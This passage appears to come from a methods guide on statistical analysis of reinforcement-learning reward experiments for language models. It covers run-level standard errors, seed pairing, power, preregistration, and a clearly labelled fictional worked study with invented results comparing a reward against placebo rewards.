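Let s₁ be the standard deviation of final scores across n₁ runs with the new reward, and s₀ the standard deviation across n₀ placebo runs. If the runs are independent,

reward-specific gain = mean(new) − mean(placebo)

SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀ )

The training run is the unit here. Eight answers to each of 1,000 problems from one trained model still count as one run.

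Researchers can also pair runs by seed. In *WinDOM* (2026), for example, the seed determined which training prompts the program selected, their order, and the sampling of rollouts. With n pairs, the team calculates the difference d within each pair, and the standard error of the average difference is

SE = s_d / √n

where s_d is the standard deviation of the differences. Pairing helps if the same seed raises or lowers both scores together. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), three pairs of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave gains of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The paired standard error is 0.10, compared with 0.44 if one ignores the pairing.

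In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), pairing runs by seed made the estimate less precise. The gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, with a standard error of 0.35 when the runs are paired and 0.27 when they are treated as independent. With only three pairs, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, and runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points. Two runs with the same seed but different rewards soon produce different rollouts, so little of the shared randomness may remain. The team should choose between the paired and independent analyses before it sees the scores.

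To compare the gain on two models, the team subtracts one gain from the other:

SE(gain on X − gain on Y) = √( SE_X² + SE_Y² )

A significant gain on X and an insignificant one on Y do not show that the reward works better on X than on Y. If the gains are 5 and 3 points and each has a standard error of 2, only X's gain is significant, but the 2-point difference between the gains has a standard error of 2.8, so it is not significant.

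These formulas account for variation from training and answer sampling on a fixed test. Wang points out that repeated runs on the same problems cannot measure the error from choosing those problems. To include that error, the team averages each problem's score over the runs in each arm, takes the difference between arms, and calculates the standard error of these differences across problems. Adding the square of this standard error to the square of the run-level standard error gives a slightly cautious estimate of the total variance.

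The number of runs depends on the gain that the team wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain δ at the usual 5% level, each arm needs about

n = 7.85 × (s₁² + s₀²) / δ²

runs, plus one or two if the result is small. If both standard deviations are 1 point, four runs per arm are enough for a 2-point gain by this formula, so five or six would be safer. With a 33-point spread in the placebo arm, detecting a 10-point gain would take about 86 runs per arm.

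### Writing the plan before the results

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, comparisons and stopping rules before collecting the results. This prevents a team from choosing an analysis because noise made its result look good, though it doesn't reduce the noise.

Zhang compared weak and strong test suites as rewards. Before the experiment, Zhang fixed the number of seeds and steps and set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss. Zhang could conclude that the loss was acceptable only if the whole interval for it lay below 1.5 points. A statistically insignificant difference would not have been enough, because it could have come from having too few runs. Zhang also published two failed checks of the labelling procedure, which led to a revised plan.

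One of Zhang's unplanned findings shows why the distinction matters. Models trained with the weak tests did 1.60 points worse on the new tasks whose original tests were weak, and they did worse for all five seeds. But five tasks accounted for 60% of the difference. Zhang then tried 106 valid ways of defining the affected group, which gave corrected p-values from 0.09 to 0.39, and labels the finding exploratory.

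With five pairs of runs, an exact test that randomly flips the sign of each difference has a minimum p-value of 1/32 (0.031) one-sided and 0.0625 two-sided. A two-sided test therefore needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 0.05 threshold, even if every difference has the same sign.

Planned tests can also weaken a striking result. Mao and colleagues planned six tests for their experiment with identical rollouts, and only one was significant after correction for the number of tests. It showed that the mid-training model's accuracy changed more, whether up or down, on the rollouts from the end of pretraining. The planned tests did not confirm that this model gained more, although an interval for the average difference on the other rollouts, 3.3 to 19.0 points, excludes zero.

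### When fewer runs are enough

A small study can support a claim about a large effect, a single model or an outcome that varies little. *QLPO* trained three models per method and found accuracies of 69.0% and 68.7%, a difference well within the spread between seeds. Answers were 27% shorter on that model and 49% shorter on another. These results support a claim that the methods differ in answer length, but not that they differ in accuracy.

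*What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed when one run can show how much a quantity varies, as with the average output of a text-generation speed-up over many prompts. It rejects a single seed for a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning, because one run can't show how another would have ended. A team with few resources can still run the ranking test, which needs no training, or limit its claim to one checkpoint and one task.

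### A complete study with invented results

In this fictional study, a team has built a judge model that scores whether each step of a solution follows from the previous ones. The team trains two models from different families, X and Y, for 300 GRPO steps. In the test, each model answers 1,000 newly written problems eight times each, using the prompts that worked best for it on practice problems.

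The preregistered plan uses the final checkpoint of every run and treats runs as independent. The team will attribute a gain to the reward's information only if the new reward beats each of three placebos, with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero. Because all three comparisons must succeed, testing three placebos doesn't make a false success more likely. A pilot suggested that the ground-truth and format-only arms would vary least across runs, so those arms get four runs each per model and the other arms get eight.

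| Reward | Runs per model | Model X: mean (SD) | Model Y: mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 52.0% | 40.0% |
| Ground truth | 4 | 68.0% (1.0) | 49.0% (1.2) |
| New reward | 8 | 64.0% (1.6) | 43.0% (1.6) |
| New reward, shuffled within each question | 8 | 57.0% (3.0) | 39.0% (2.0) |
| Random | 8 | 58.0% (5.0) | 38.0% (2.4) |
| Format only | 4 | 56.0% (1.2) | 41.5% (1.0) |

On model X, the new reward gains 7.0 points over the shuffled one, with a standard error of √(1.6²/8 + 3.0²/8) ≈ 1.20. Welch's method, which allows for few runs and unequal spreads, gives a multiplier of 2.21, so the interval is 7.0 ± 2.7. The same method gives the other intervals.

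| Comparison | Model X: gain (95% interval) | Model Y: gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| New reward − shuffled | 7.0 (4.3 to 9.7) | 4.0 (2.0 to 6.0) |
| New reward − random | 6.0 (1.8 to 10.2) | 5.0 (2.8 to 7.2) |
| New reward − format only | 8.0 (6.1 to 9.9) | 1.5 (−0.2 to 3.2) |
| Ground truth − shuffled | 11.0 (8.4 to 13.6) | 10.0 (7.9 to 12.1) |

Both models learned well from correct answers, so a failure of the new reward would count against it. On X, the new reward meets the planned criterion. On Y, it clearly beats the shuffled and random rewards but not the format-only one. The shuffled and random rewards don't favour good layout, so better formatting could explain most of the gain on Y.

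The gain over the format-only reward is 6.5 points larger on X than on Y, with an interval of 4.1 to 8.9, so the models differ on this gain. The gain over the shuffled reward is 3.0 points larger on X, but the interval of −0.1 to 6.1 includes zero, so it is unclear whether the models differ on that one.

The choice of problems adds some uncertainty. If the differences between arms have a standard deviation of 20 points across the 1,000 problems, the standard error is 0.63 points. Including this widens the interval for the difference between the new reward and the shuffled one on X to about 4.0 to 10.0, which does not change the conclusion.

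The eight random-reward runs on X fell into two groups, which the averages hide. Three ended between 63.5% and 64.5%, and five between 53.6% and 55.2%. The new reward reliably produced an improvement that random rewards produced only sometimes. With only one random run, the team would have had a five-in-eight chance of reporting a gain of about 10 points over random rewards and a three-in-eight chance of reporting none.

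Before training, experts labelled 300 pairs of solutions for each model, one pair per question. Both solutions in a pair reached the correct answer and had similar length and format, but only one had a sound argument. The judge ranked the sound solution higher in 63% of X's pairs (57.5% to 68.5%) and 52% of Y's (46% to 58%). The team also drew 256 answers per problem from untrained X and from one randomly chosen trained version of X. The trained version solved 14 problems that the untrained one had failed. Given 256 new attempts at each of those 14, the untrained model solved 11. Experts found no valid solution among the trained model's answers to the other three.

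The study needs 32 runs per model, or 64 in total. If each run takes 24 hours on eight processors, as in the runs by Shao and colleagues, the study will use 12,288 processor-hours. Small pilots can use far less. The identical-rollout experiment by Mao and colleagues also had 64 runs, but it used about 17 processor-hours because it trained only small add-on modules on short, stored answers.

The results support the four possible claims about the reward to different degrees:

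- **The score rose.** This holds for both models, by 12.0 points on X and 3.0 on Y.
- **The reward's information caused the rise.** The evidence supports this on X, where the smallest gain over a placebo is 6.0 points. On Y, the team cannot rule out that rewarding the format alone would have done as well.
- **The information tracks sound reasoning.** The judge has a modest ability to recognise sound arguments in X's solutions and no demonstrated ability in Y's. Subtler features, such as a confident tone, could still explain the result on X.
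- **The model gained new abilities.** The study provides no evidence of this for X and did not test it for Y.
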